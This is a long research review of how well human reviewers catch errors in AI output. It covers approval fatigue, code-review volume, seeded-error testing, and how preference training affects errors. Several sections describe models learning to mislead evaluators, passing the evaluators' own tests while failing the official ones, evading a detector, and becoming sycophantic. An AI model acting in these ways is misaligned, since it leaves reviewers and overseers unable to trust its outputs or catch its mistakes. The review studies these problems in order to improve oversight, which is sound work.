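In the coding experiment, a visible failure seemed to make participants more alert only briefly, if at all. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Over the whole experiment, a visible failure made no difference to later detection. Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before one and 40% of those that came after.

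### More outputs than people can read

An agent that asks permission for each important step can interrupt its user many times in a session. Mitchell and colleagues call the result "approval fatigue", in which users keep approving the prompts but stop paying close attention to them. Much of their evidence about coding agents comes from developers' own accounts, which give little indication of how often this happens. A student similarly told Dissanayake and colleagues that even a long exchange with an agent could be mindless if the user mostly typed "yes", "no" or "this did not work, fix this".

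Code review is a related kind of approval. Developers submit changes to shared code as pull requests, and a colleague normally reviews each one before it takes effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company through 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output of pull requests. They took until the tenth month to reach the target, and by then AI was writing about 90% of new requests.

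The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| A human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
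| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The percentages understate the change because the total grew so much. For every 100 pull requests before, about 11 had no human review. For every 310 afterwards, the figure was about 99. The typical reviewer went on writing comments on about three requests a month, and most of her extra work consisted of silent approvals. (A silent approval can follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong, so it is only a rough sign of inattention.)

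Nevertheless, He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed and the rate of follow-up fixes both stayed flat. The automated reviewers may have caught what people would have caught, or the lost human reviews may not have been catching much. There may also be damage that these measures don't capture, since they miss many defects and anything that takes longer to surface. The study shows clearly that volume reduces human review, but not how many more errors get through as a result.

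Evidence from public projects is weaker. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organizations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of ordinary pull requests. The rate was typically lower for pull requests with traces of AI use, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. This gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so it may come from the habits of a few prolific contributors rather than a general tendency to accept AI-written code without review.

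### Loss of skill

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating a job takes away the practice people need to step in when the automation fails. The better the system, the less often its operators do the work by hand. As Mitchell and colleagues put her argument, this leaves operators least prepared when they are most needed. A doctor who has relied on a model to sort letters for three years could find it hard to say why a borderline case is urgent, although she would have known when she started.

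The argument is that reviewers need skill to catch errors and that using the tool erodes this skill. The evidence for the first claim is fairly good. In the mammography experiment, very experienced readers caught more than twice as many wrong suggestions as inexperienced ones. In the coding experiment, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

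The second step is harder to establish. One graduate student told Dissanayake and colleagues that their coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI now generated everything. Yet in the experiment, people with more experience of AI agents caught about as many defects as people with less. That comparison can't show whether using AI erodes skill, since heavy users may have been better programmers to begin with. To measure any loss of skill, researchers have to test the same people working without AI, once before they start using it and again after months of use.

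Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that the effects are modest and will fade as people adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person is expected to authorize. This difference is real, but it supports the claim that reviewing agents is hard more strongly than the claim that skills will decay.

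### Whether review can save time and check everything

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that some of these problems are unavoidable. Their paper, which has not yet been peer reviewed, is about policing in the United Kingdom, where political leaders hope that language models will relieve officers of paperwork.

1. An older police tool produced a score, such as the probability of a facial match, and an officer weighed it against facts that the tool did not have. A language model does the analysis itself, for example by summarizing a case file.
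2. To find an error in that analysis, the officer must already know the correct analysis or work it out.
3. If she already knows it, she did not need the model. If she works it out, she repeats the work that the model was supposed to save.
4. So the police can have the time savings only to the extent that they relax the checking.

Checking an answer can be much quicker than producing it, so the second premise doesn't always hold. A reviewer can expose the refund defect with one well-chosen test, without writing the program again. The law students also reviewed debt cases faster with an assistant that quoted the passages it relied on.

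The premise holds much better for omissions. If a summary of a 200-page case file leaves out a threat against a witness, no sentence in the summary looks wrong. The officer can discover the gap only by reading the file or searching it for threats, and she may not think to search. The premise also holds for slanted wording, where accurate statements together give a misleading impression.

Selective review is meant to save time by relaxing checks where they matter least. Suppose officers would need 30 minutes to write each of 1,000 summaries, or 500 hours in total. Redoing every summary to check it would save no time. Redoing only the 200 that the model is least sure of would take 100 hours and save 400, but it would leave every error in the other 800 uncorrected. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many of the errors are among the 200.

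Relins and Birks see a problem with having officers check only high-stakes outputs, because the person who chooses what to check often can't know how others will use it later. A summary of an incident may seem routine until a supervisor relies on it to decide whether a child needs protection. Selecting outputs by the model's confidence avoids this problem, but somebody must first test whether low confidence identifies errors, and that requires agreement on what an error is. Relins and Birks think no such agreement exists for most of what people now ask these models to do.

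Relins and Birks seem to be right about narrative assessments of how dangerous someone is. They are less convincing about whether the names, dates and injuries in a summary match the file, since two careful readers could settle that. Their argument refutes the promise of full time savings with full checking, so police forces have good reason to distrust anyone who offers both. It doesn't rule out saving part of the time on tasks where errors can be counted. They recommend pausing operational use until researchers have developed ways to evaluate the models on particular policing tasks.

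### Remedies that researchers have tested

If seeing the model's answer first distorts reviewers' judgement, the obvious remedy is to have them record their own judgement before they see it. Ghanem (2026) explains in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer an independent check on it. Recording a view first is a form of cognitive forcing, a group of methods that make people think about a problem before or while they get help. Dissanayake and colleagues cite experiments in which cognitive forcing reduced overreliance on AI.

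However, relying less on the AI does not always reduce errors. The clinicians in Campagner and colleagues' seven studies all gave their own diagnosis first, and in four of the studies they still did worse than the AI alone. Answering first also takes as long as doing the task unaided, a drawback that Relins and Birks describe. It therefore makes most sense for cases in which the reviewer is likely to do at least as well as the model.

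A better display of the model's work may also help reviewers, and this has been tested directly. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues first compared three ways of summarizing what a web-browsing agent had done. People found errors least often with a flowchart of its steps and most often with a list of the task's requirements. The researchers then built an interface that showed the requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it with twelve people. Participants found errors faster (Hedges' g = −0.65 for time), but their accuracy hardly improved (g = 0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (g = 0.85). Twelve people are too few for precise estimates, but a hospital that judged this display by speed and user confidence would have overestimated how much it improved accuracy.

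The displays helped less than hoped, partly because participants often justified a wrong answer by saying the agent had followed a reasonable process. A tidy account of the process can make this worse, since an agent can take sensible steps and still misread a page.

Training alone seems not to be enough. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had taken a 20-hour course on AI and still did worse with flawed advice. But both groups had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether they would have done even worse without it. Practice with feedback on results may help more. In the coding experiment, participants saw how their first three solutions had performed, and their catch rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. More of their checks addressed the risks of the particular task, though they did not check more often. Every participant saw the results, so some of the gain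 may have come from practice alone, but it fits with tentative evidence that outcome feedback helps people work with AI.

In an automated pre-check, a program examines an output before a person does. These checks can be very effective for the errors they cover, and participants in the coding experiment readily identified the faulty code when a test failed. But a passed check can lead reviewers to miss errors it doesn't cover. When the tests passed, one participant "assumed the solution was correct" despite the researchers' warning. Relins and Birks cite a 2025 study by Rein in which AI-written code that passed its automatic tests was often still unfit for use.

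Other automated checks use a second language model as a judge. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent AI systems. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. They estimated that an independent judge that read this evidence could have reached 74% of the failures, compared with 33% for human review. But these figures are the opinion of another language model that read the records, and nobody reran the agents with a judge, so they suggest only that the idea is worth trying.

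*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79% of surveyed developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their reviews, but its results do not support the claim that using AI solves the problem of review volume. The direction of cause is uncertain, because developers who are already overwhelmed may be the ones who turn to AI.

### Measuring the catch rate with seeded errors

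An organization can test its reviewers by planting known errors among the outputs and counting how many they catch. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missed errors could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. A hospital that did this would need a way to withdraw each planted error before it reached a patient.

Planting errors saves a lot of time when real ones are rare. With a 2% error rate, a reviewer has to read about 10,000 letters to encounter 200 real errors, and someone else has to work out which letters were wrong. If the hospital plants 200 errors instead and she catches 120, her catch rate on them is 60%, give or take about 7 percentage points. With only 20 planted errors, the margin would be about 21 points.

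Planting errors in the work, or seeding, can measure how well reviewers perform. The coding experiment used it to show that confidence was a poor guide to performance. The experiment did not test whether seeding also makes reviewers better. It might, because it makes errors less rare, but this is a guess.

A high score on planted errors can also be misleading. Ghanem, writing about software security, gives a formula for the share of cases in which an error occurs and escapes the check:

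P(escape) = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

Here b is the probability that the model gets a given case wrong, and t is the probability that the reviewer would miss the error. E[b] and E[t] are their averages over all cases. Cov(b, t) is their covariance, which is positive when the cases that are hard for the model are also hard for the reviewer.

Suppose half the letters are easy and half are hard. The model gets 2% of the easy ones and 18% of the hard ones wrong, an average of 10%. The reviewer misses 20% of errors in easy letters and 60% in hard ones, an average of 40%. Then 5.6% of letters go out with an error, compared with 4% if difficulty affected neither the model nor the reviewer. The rate is higher because most of the model's errors are in hard letters, where the reviewer misses more of them.

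If the hospital plants errors evenly among easy and hard letters, it will measure a catch rate of 60%, but the reviewer catches only 44% of the model's own errors. Ghanem proposes measuring this gap by dividing the miss rate on the model's own errors by the miss rate on independently planted ones, which here gives 56 / 40, or 1.4. A ratio above 1 means the reviewer and the model tend to fail on the same cases. A simpler precaution is to plant copies of mistakes the model has made.

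### Proposals without a direct test

Several other remedies are reasonable given the causes above, but little direct evidence supports them. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts that divide long-running oversight among several people. He and colleagues advise companies to set targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output, and to decide in advance which changes may skip human review. The appointment experiment gives some indirect support for limiting workload, because people did worse when they had more than 18 patients to place. But they were not reviewing a model's output, and the right limit for a doctor reading summaries is unknown.

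To counter loss of skill, Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people regularly do the underlying task without AI. A hospital could have its doctors sort one batch of letters a month unaided. This would also produce records of where the doctors are reliable, which are necessary for deferral, so it could be worth doing even if it preserved little skill.

In *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch suggests showing users the probability of each output, teaching them how the system reasons, and making sure they feel accountable for their own decisions. Showing probabilities is perhaps the least promising, because the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant average benefit from showing people the AI's confidence.

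Organizations could also watch for warning signs, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. In the coding experiment, participants spent 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they missed, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. Heart rate and breathing did not distinguish the fixed defects from the missed ones, and eye movements did not do so reliably. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge performance. Reviewers who know the hospital is timing them may also leave letters open longer without reading them more closely.

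### The objection to friction

Many of these remedies deliberately slow people down, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users prefer systems that do less to curb overreliance. A developer who adds a compulsory pause may therefore lose customers to one who doesn't, and an employee with a deadline will look for a way around it. The company that He and colleagues studied eventually began routing some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, which cut the wait for a human reviewer.

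Friction may still reduce errors when users dislike it, but their dislike is a good reason to use it sparingly. Mitchell and colleagues propose specifying in advance which actions an agent may take alone, and letting it finish a logical unit of work before a person reviews the whole batch. A pharmacist could then approve a routine summary with one click but have to enter the dose herself for methotrexate. She is more likely to tolerate an extra step if she understands the reason for it and has to do it twice a day rather than two hundred times.

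### Oversight rules and responsibility

Green, whose work Mitchell and colleagues cite, argues that rules requiring human oversight can legitimize flawed systems. A government agency might be unable to defend letting an unreliable program decide who receives a benefit. But if the law allows the program as long as an official reviews its decisions, the agency can adopt it and cite the review as a safeguard. If the official caught only a fifth of the errors, as the inexperienced radiologists did, most would remain, even though the public had been told that someone was checking.

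Defenders of such rules reply that the rules assign responsibility. Someone who has lost a benefit needs a person who must answer for the decision and can reverse it, and a program can't do this. Ghanem is willing to replace human checks with automated ones where those work, but still reserves for people accountability and the authority to decide what a system should do and to halt it.

The reply is sound, but naming an official does not make the decisions more accurate. Dissanayake and colleagues observe that users can keep formal responsibility for work they don't understand well enough to be responsible for. If an official has four minutes per case and no way to see the evidence, the rule mainly determines whom to blame. It would be fairer to put the burden on the agency, since it chose the system and set the workload. The agency would have to measure how often its reviewers catch errors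 and how often they override correct outputs before it relies on them.

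## How preference training affects the errors reviewers see

Training a model on human preferences may change the share of its errors that reviewers catch, because it changes which errors the model makes and how they look. In the hospital example, further training lowered the error rate from 8% to 6%. If a reviewer catches 60% of the errors both before and after the training, the number of wrong letters she misses falls from 32 to 24 per 1,000 letters. If her catch rate drops below about 47% after the training, she misses more errors than before.

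Preference training can lower a reviewer's catch rate while also reducing the number of errors she misses. It mostly removes errors that raters notice, so the remaining errors are harder to notice. Suppose 50 of the original 80 errors are obvious and 30 are subtle, and the reviewer catches 40 of the obvious errors and 8 of the subtle ones. If training removes 40 of the obvious errors and she catches the same share of each kind as before, her catch rate falls from 60% to 40%, but she misses only 24 errors instead of 32.

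If preference training makes the same error harder to spot, that is worse than if it only changes which errors the model makes. To separate the two effects, researchers have to test people on cases that the model gets wrong both before and after training.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, made this comparison on two tasks. In the first, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters answered two-choice questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens and wrote an argument for its choice. In the second, a DeepSeek model of the same size wrote Python programs. A program counted as correct only if it passed every official test, about 34 per problem.

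The researchers trained the question-answering model separately with two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of arguments on the same task and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two models. They had too little human data to train a reward model for programming. Their evaluators usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest official tests. This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as the evaluators' verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

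Thirty-five people with experience in reading and question-answering then judged the answers. They could consult the passage and had three minutes for each answer. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs, which they could run, and had ten minutes for each. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. The catch rates below are the shares of wrong outputs that evaluators did not approve, counting only items that the model got wrong both before and after training.

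| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before and after | Catch rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0%, 65.1% | 59%, 35% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 points | 46.7%, 70.2% | 53%, 30% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6%, 47.9% | 70%, 52% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models' accuracy hardly improved. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, which is worse than chance. If a hospital's reviewer went from catching 59% of errors to 35%, and the model still made 80 errors in 1,000 letters, she would miss 52 errors instead of 33.

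The evaluators were no less careful when judging the trained model. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after the model's training. On the programs, they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Yet between 71% and 90% of them, depending on the setting, made more mistakes when judging the trained model.

Before preference training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards they were more consistent, and the evidence they invented was more convincing. Wrong programs had typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but after training some passed all of the evaluator's tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 27% of the official tests, compared with 58% for the untrained model's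 program. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with more complicated logic and fewer separate functions.

Wen and colleagues also tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at spotting bad code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than chance on the newly trained models.

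The models were small by current standards, and three minutes is very little time to check a claim against a long passage. The programming reward also made it easy for a model to do well on simple tests without solving the problem. A pharmacist with the chart open and no time limit would presumably catch more errors than these evaluators did, though preference training could still reduce the share of the model's errors she catches.

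### A dispute over the training set-up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the experiment's code and found serious problems. During training, the question-answering model received only a short opening section of each story. The researchers asked GPT-4o to compare the shortened stories with the originals, and it judged that 86 to 88% of the shortened ones did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right.

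Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model, Llama 3.1, and gave both the model and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept Llama 3.1 but again cut the stories short and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance as the reward rose, whereas it had fallen in their rerun of the original set-up.

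They re-ran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluations, so their work can't show how a newer model would affect reviewers' catch rates. The programming task had a milder version of the same fault, with about 30% of the problem descriptions cut off, and a limit on output length may have encouraged dense code. They would still be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the programming result.

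The original researchers respond in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They say that many companies also have to cut off long inputs because they lack computing power. They also say they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate human raters, who don't have time to check a long text for every answer. The second point is fair, since a rater who compares summaries without opening the chart is in a similar position. But it doesn't explain why the model in training should lack the passage too. A model that can't find the right answer can raise its reward only by making its answers sound better.

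The critics do not dispute that evaluators approved more wrong answers from these particular models, but they question whether ordinary RLHF would produce models like them. Together, the two sets of results suggest that training teaches models to be persuasive when neither the model nor the reward has access to the facts, and to be accurate when both do. Consistent with this, when Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead of imitated approval in a further experiment, accuracy improved and the models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

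*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that more than 80% of responses got the top satisfaction rating after RLHF, but misleading language also became more common. On political questions, weasel words rose by about 9.8% and empty rhetoric by 6.1%. These results don't show whether a reader checking the outputs would have missed more errors.

### How training magnifies a small bias

A model can also mislead through sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user at the expense of correctness. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out how raters' slight preference for answers that agree with the user can become a strong preference in the model.

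Suppose a doctor tells a model that she thinks a patient takes methotrexate every day and asks it to confirm. Agreeing would be wrong, but at first the model is equally likely to agree or correct her. If raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a reward 0.2 higher than the correction. With the drift penalty β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the agreeing answer by exp(0.2 / 0.1), or about 7.4, so the model gives the wrong answer 88% of the time.

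A weaker penalty would let the wrong answer's probability rise further. The probability would reach only 55%, the same as the raters' own rate, with β at 1, but 98% with β at 0.05.

Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Let A be 1 if an output agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Training then changes the probability of agreement by

Cov(A, exp(r / β)) / Z(x)

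The covariance is taken over the starting model's outputs, r is the reward, and Z(x) is the average of exp(r / β) over those outputs. The β here is the inverse of the β that Shapira and colleagues use. In the example, the covariance is 1.60 and Z(x) is 4.19, which gives the rise of 38 percentage points. Sycophancy increases whenever agreeing outputs have a higher average exp(r / β) than correcting ones.

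This error therefore stays fairly rare if the starting model almost always answers correctly. If the starting model agreed with the doctor only once in 1,000 attempts, the same reward gap would raise that to about 7 in 1,000.

A few very appealing answers can also outweigh many poor ones. Suppose 19 in 20 agreeing answers get a reward 0.1 lower than corrections do, but one in 20 is so appealing that it gets a reward 0.5 higher. On average, agreeing answers get a lower reward than corrections. With β at 1, training lowers the probability of agreement from 50% to 48.5%. With β at 0.1, training raises it to 89%, because the exponential gives much more weight to the few appealing answers. A developer who checked only average rewards would miss the problem.

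The bias toward agreement comes from the comparisons. A rater may prefer an answer that agrees with the user because it seems kinder, or because the rater shares the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the second cause is strongest when raters wrote the prompt themselves, but they have not tested this. If they are right, it would be especially risky to train a model on ratings from reviewers who score the replies to their own questions.

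To test how often rewards favour agreement, the researchers took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they had a model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement got the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. The researchers then used the reward model to pick the best of several answers. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement had scored higher and fell on the rest. The reward therefore pushed the model towards the truth on most of these questions, which descriptions of RLHF as a cause of sycophancy can leave out.

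Chandna and colleagues also distinguish hired raters from users. They accept that training on users' feedback has led real products to mislead people, but doubt that training on hired raters' judgements has done so to the same extent. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts. Shapira and colleagues cite public accounts that attribute such problems to giving too much weight to short-term preference signals.

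Sycophancy is especially harmful to review because it leads the model to repeat the reviewer's own errors. If a reviewer asks about a dose and mentions her mistaken view of it, a sycophantic model agrees with her, and she may take the answer as confirmation.

### Agreement before and after post-training

This behaviour also has sources other than preference training. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of openly available models, from pretrained models to released products. Most had 7 or 8 billion parameters. The researchers gave each version multiple-choice questions and measured how far a suggestion such as "I think the answer is B" changed the probabilities the model assigned to the answers.

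Yao and colleagues found two kinds of sycophancy with different origins. In the first, a model defers to a claim that appears in the prompt along with the question. Every pretrained model they tested already did this, and deferred more to a professor's opinion than to that of a stranger who was usually wrong. They chose ten pairs of suggestions to compare, and in 196 of 200 cases a pretrained model and its released version responded more to the same suggestion in the pair.

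Some of this apparent deference comes from the mention of an answer rather than anyone's endorsement of it. Mentioning that B was one of the options had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement of B.

Post-training made the models change their answers less often in this setting, mostly because it made them more confident in those answers. Suppose a pretrained model considers the right answer three times as likely as a wrong answer, B. A suggestion that multiplies the odds of B by five makes the model switch to B. If post-training makes the right answer 100 times as likely as B, the same suggestion still multiplies the odds of B by five, but the model keeps the right answer. Higher confidence in a wrong answer would also make the model less likely to change it when a reviewer suggests the right one.

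The second kind appears in conversation, when a model has answered correctly and the user objects. Yao and colleagues tested this with the reply "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", which gives no reason and names no alternative. Pretrained models mostly kept their answers, but every post-trained version gave them up more often. The released models abandoned more than half of the answers they held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly, depending on the model.

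Naming an alternative had a stronger effect. Post-trained models switched from a right answer to B in 12 to 52% of cases when "I think the answer is B" came before they had answered, and in 61 to 100% when it came afterwards.

Supervised fine-tuning, which comes before preference training, can also make models more likely to give way. In the Tülu 3 family, this tendency was highest after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training with DPO then reduced it. In the OLMo 2 family, it grew at every stage. The researchers could measure only three pretrained models in conversation, and they tested short multiple-choice answers, so models that reason at length before answering may behave differently.

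*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) gives two more examples of how much the details of training matter, which suggest that post-training can reduce sycophancy as well as increase it. Meta's Llama 3.3 has the same pretrained model as Llama 3.1 70B but newer post-training, and it agreed with users' errors about a tenth as often. A DPO-trained descendant of Mistral 7B was 3.6 times as sycophantic as the original.

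When a model changes its answer after a reviewer objects, the change is very weak evidence that the original answer was wrong. A pharmacist who doubts a correct dose might type "Are you sure?" and see the model apologize and change it. Many models would have done so whether or not the dose was right, so she would learn more by checking the chart.

### Tired approvals and strained raters

So far, training has affected review. Mitchell and colleagues argue that review can also affect training, through a feedback loop with four steps.

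1. An overseer grows tired and approves outputs after a quick look, provided that they read well.
2. The developer treats her approvals as a sign of success and trains the model on them.
3. The model produces more of what she approves quickly, such as confident summaries and simplified plans.
4. These outputs give her less reason to look closely, so her approvals become even less careful.

This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever a developer rewards approval and approval is no longer a good sign that someone has checked the work. The calculation by Shapira and colleagues makes the third step more plausible, since a small bias in the approvals could become a large one in the model.

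Mitchell and colleagues call this loop "potential" and do not measure it, but they cite evidence related to some of the steps, including research in which people trusted and preferred sycophantic models. To test the whole loop, someone would have to train a model on approvals from tired reviewers, give its outputs to other reviewers, and check whether they caught fewer errors. The loop also depends on the second step. If a hospital's supplier doesn't train the model on approvals from the hospital's reviewers, tired reviewers will still let errors through but won't make the next version worse.

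*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stress or distressing work could change what raters prefer when they supply comparisons before release. If so, the reward model learns an average of raters' choices in different states, weighted by how common each state is.

The share of strained raters could change which answer training favours. Suppose, as an invented example, that rested raters prefer an accurate answer to a soothing one 70% of the time, and strained raters do so 40% of the time. If strained raters make half of the comparisons, the accurate answer wins 55% of them and still gets the higher reward. If they make 80% of the comparisons, it wins only 46%, and training will favour the soothing answer.

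Random mistakes tend to cancel out as the dataset grows, but strained raters all err in the same direction, so collecting more comparisons under the same conditions would not help. Checking whether raters agree would not reveal the problem either, because people working under the same pressure may make the same mistakes.

This too is a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present no measurements of raters and point out that most public evidence of strain comes from people who label harmful content. There is less evidence about people who rank ordinary answers, although the same workers may do both jobs. Public preference datasets often record when a rater made a choice, but rarely how long she had been working or what she had seen that day. A developer could collect this information fairly easily and check whether preferences shift over a working day.

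### Better-informed raters and AI assistance

One way to address all these problems is to improve the raters' judgements. Wen and colleagues' evaluators were already fairly skilled, so giving raters more time and information may matter more than finding better raters. The people who set the correct answers for the reading task had no time limit, and several of them judged each question. A developer could do the same for a sample of its training data, though each comparison would cost much more. For medical summaries, giving raters the chart and enough time to read it would help.

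Developers can also have another model help the rater. For example, an AI critic can point out possible faults in an output, as in McAleese and colleagues' *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). Wen and colleagues note that most research on such assistance has not tested it on subtle, misleading errors, which matter most here.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested two other kinds of assistance. In total, 416 people made 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items, which included factual questions, signs of deception and unsafe plans by AI agents. In one method, a Claude Sonnet model offered three possible answers in random order, with a short reason for each. In the other, a Gemini model divided the task into parts, filled in those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. The results below are majority answers from groups of three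 raters.

| | Without assistance | With assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Three possible answers (Sonnet): all items | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Three possible answers (Sonnet): items that Sonnet alone got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Divided task (Gemini): all items | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Divided task (Gemini): items that Gemini alone got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

With a model's help, raters' overall accuracy hardly changed, but they were right much less often on items the model got wrong. This was offset by their accuracy on items it got right, which rose by 7.3 points with Sonnet and 11.5 with Gemini. Out of every 1,000 items, unassisted raters correctly answered about 127 that Sonnet got wrong. With Sonnet's help, they correctly answered only about 70.

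That is a bad tradeoff if the answers will be used to train or check the same model, because the most valuable answers correct its mistakes. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would probably have adopted the Gemini method. In a safety test, raters also did worse with assistance on detailed unsafe plans. They judged 89.7% of these plans correctly without help, compared with 81.2% and 84.9% with the two kinds of assistance.

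Offering alternatives did little to prevent this. On one test of deception, when Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, only 11% of the raters who picked a suggestion chose the right one. When the task was divided into parts, Gemini had already filled in 96% of them on questions about cultural knowledge, so raters mostly reviewed its work instead of adding their own.

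Shi and colleagues warn that their comparisons are observational, so differences between the groups could explain part of the result. They also used each method with only one model, and the assistants could not search the web, while the models they were compared with could on some tasks. However, the fall in useful corrections was large for both methods and resembles the anchoring that researchers have found in radiologists.

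The unassisted judgements were still valuable because the raters got some items right that Sonnet got wrong. A perfect rule for choosing between Sonnet's answer and the raters' would have been right on 78.0% of the items, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. But it is hard to tell when to trust the raters over the model, and the practical rules the researchers tried were far less accurate than the perfect rule. Across 260 combinations of dataset and method, even the best rule for each did 0.3 points worse on average than the better of the two sources.

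AI critics can also have the opposite fault. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that language models tend to criticize correct code, and that more detailed instructions can make this worse. A rater who trusts such a critic would mark down good outputs. A reviewer who used one at runtime would probably have a higher false-override rate, and if the model under review is accurate, even a small increase could cancel the benefit of review.

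### Rewards and audits tied to the right answer

When a program can check the output, developers can base the reward on that check and avoid raters' biases altogether. Wen and colleagues used such a reward in their programming experiment, but the model still produced code that misled people, because the two simple tests behind the reward covered too little of what the code had to do. The reward needs to cover the errors that matter. A program could check every dose in a discharge summary against the chart, but it would be much harder to write one that could detect a misleading account of the patient's progress.

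A developer can also correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty whenever an output agrees with a user's false belief. In the methotrexate example, a penalty of 0.2 would exactly cancel the raters' bias and keep the rate of wrong answers at its original 50%. They prove that their correction changes the trained model as little as possible while preventing training from increasing sycophancy. However, it doesn't reduce the sycophancy the model already had, so the model would still mislead the doctor half the time.

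To apply the penalty, the developer must also be able to detect agreement reliably and know which beliefs are false. Shapira and colleagues did not test their version in training, although they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. A model could learn to agree in ways the detector misses, for example by presenting only the evidence that favours the user's view.

A team can audit approvals in a similar way, by comparing a sample with the right answers before training on them. This would show how often each reviewer approved wrong outputs and whether she did so more often late in a shift. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest checking whether an agent's style changes, for instance towards more confident summaries, as its overseer shows signs of fatigue. This method is new, and they have not tried it.

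An audit should cover the model as well as the reviewers, because a developer who reads a few outputs after training may be misled in the same way as the raters. Wen and colleagues say this of themselves. Rising approval is therefore weak evidence of improvement unless someone has also measured accuracy.

A hospital could repeat this comparison each time its supplier updates the model. It would take old letters that both versions get wrong, show each reviewer only one version's output for each letter, and compare the catch rates. With 200 wrong outputs from each version, a fall from 59% to 35% would be far too large to attribute to chance. Finding enough letters would be hard, because if each version makes errors on 5% of letters, the hospital would need at least 4,000 with known answers, and considerably more if the two versions tend to fail on different letters.
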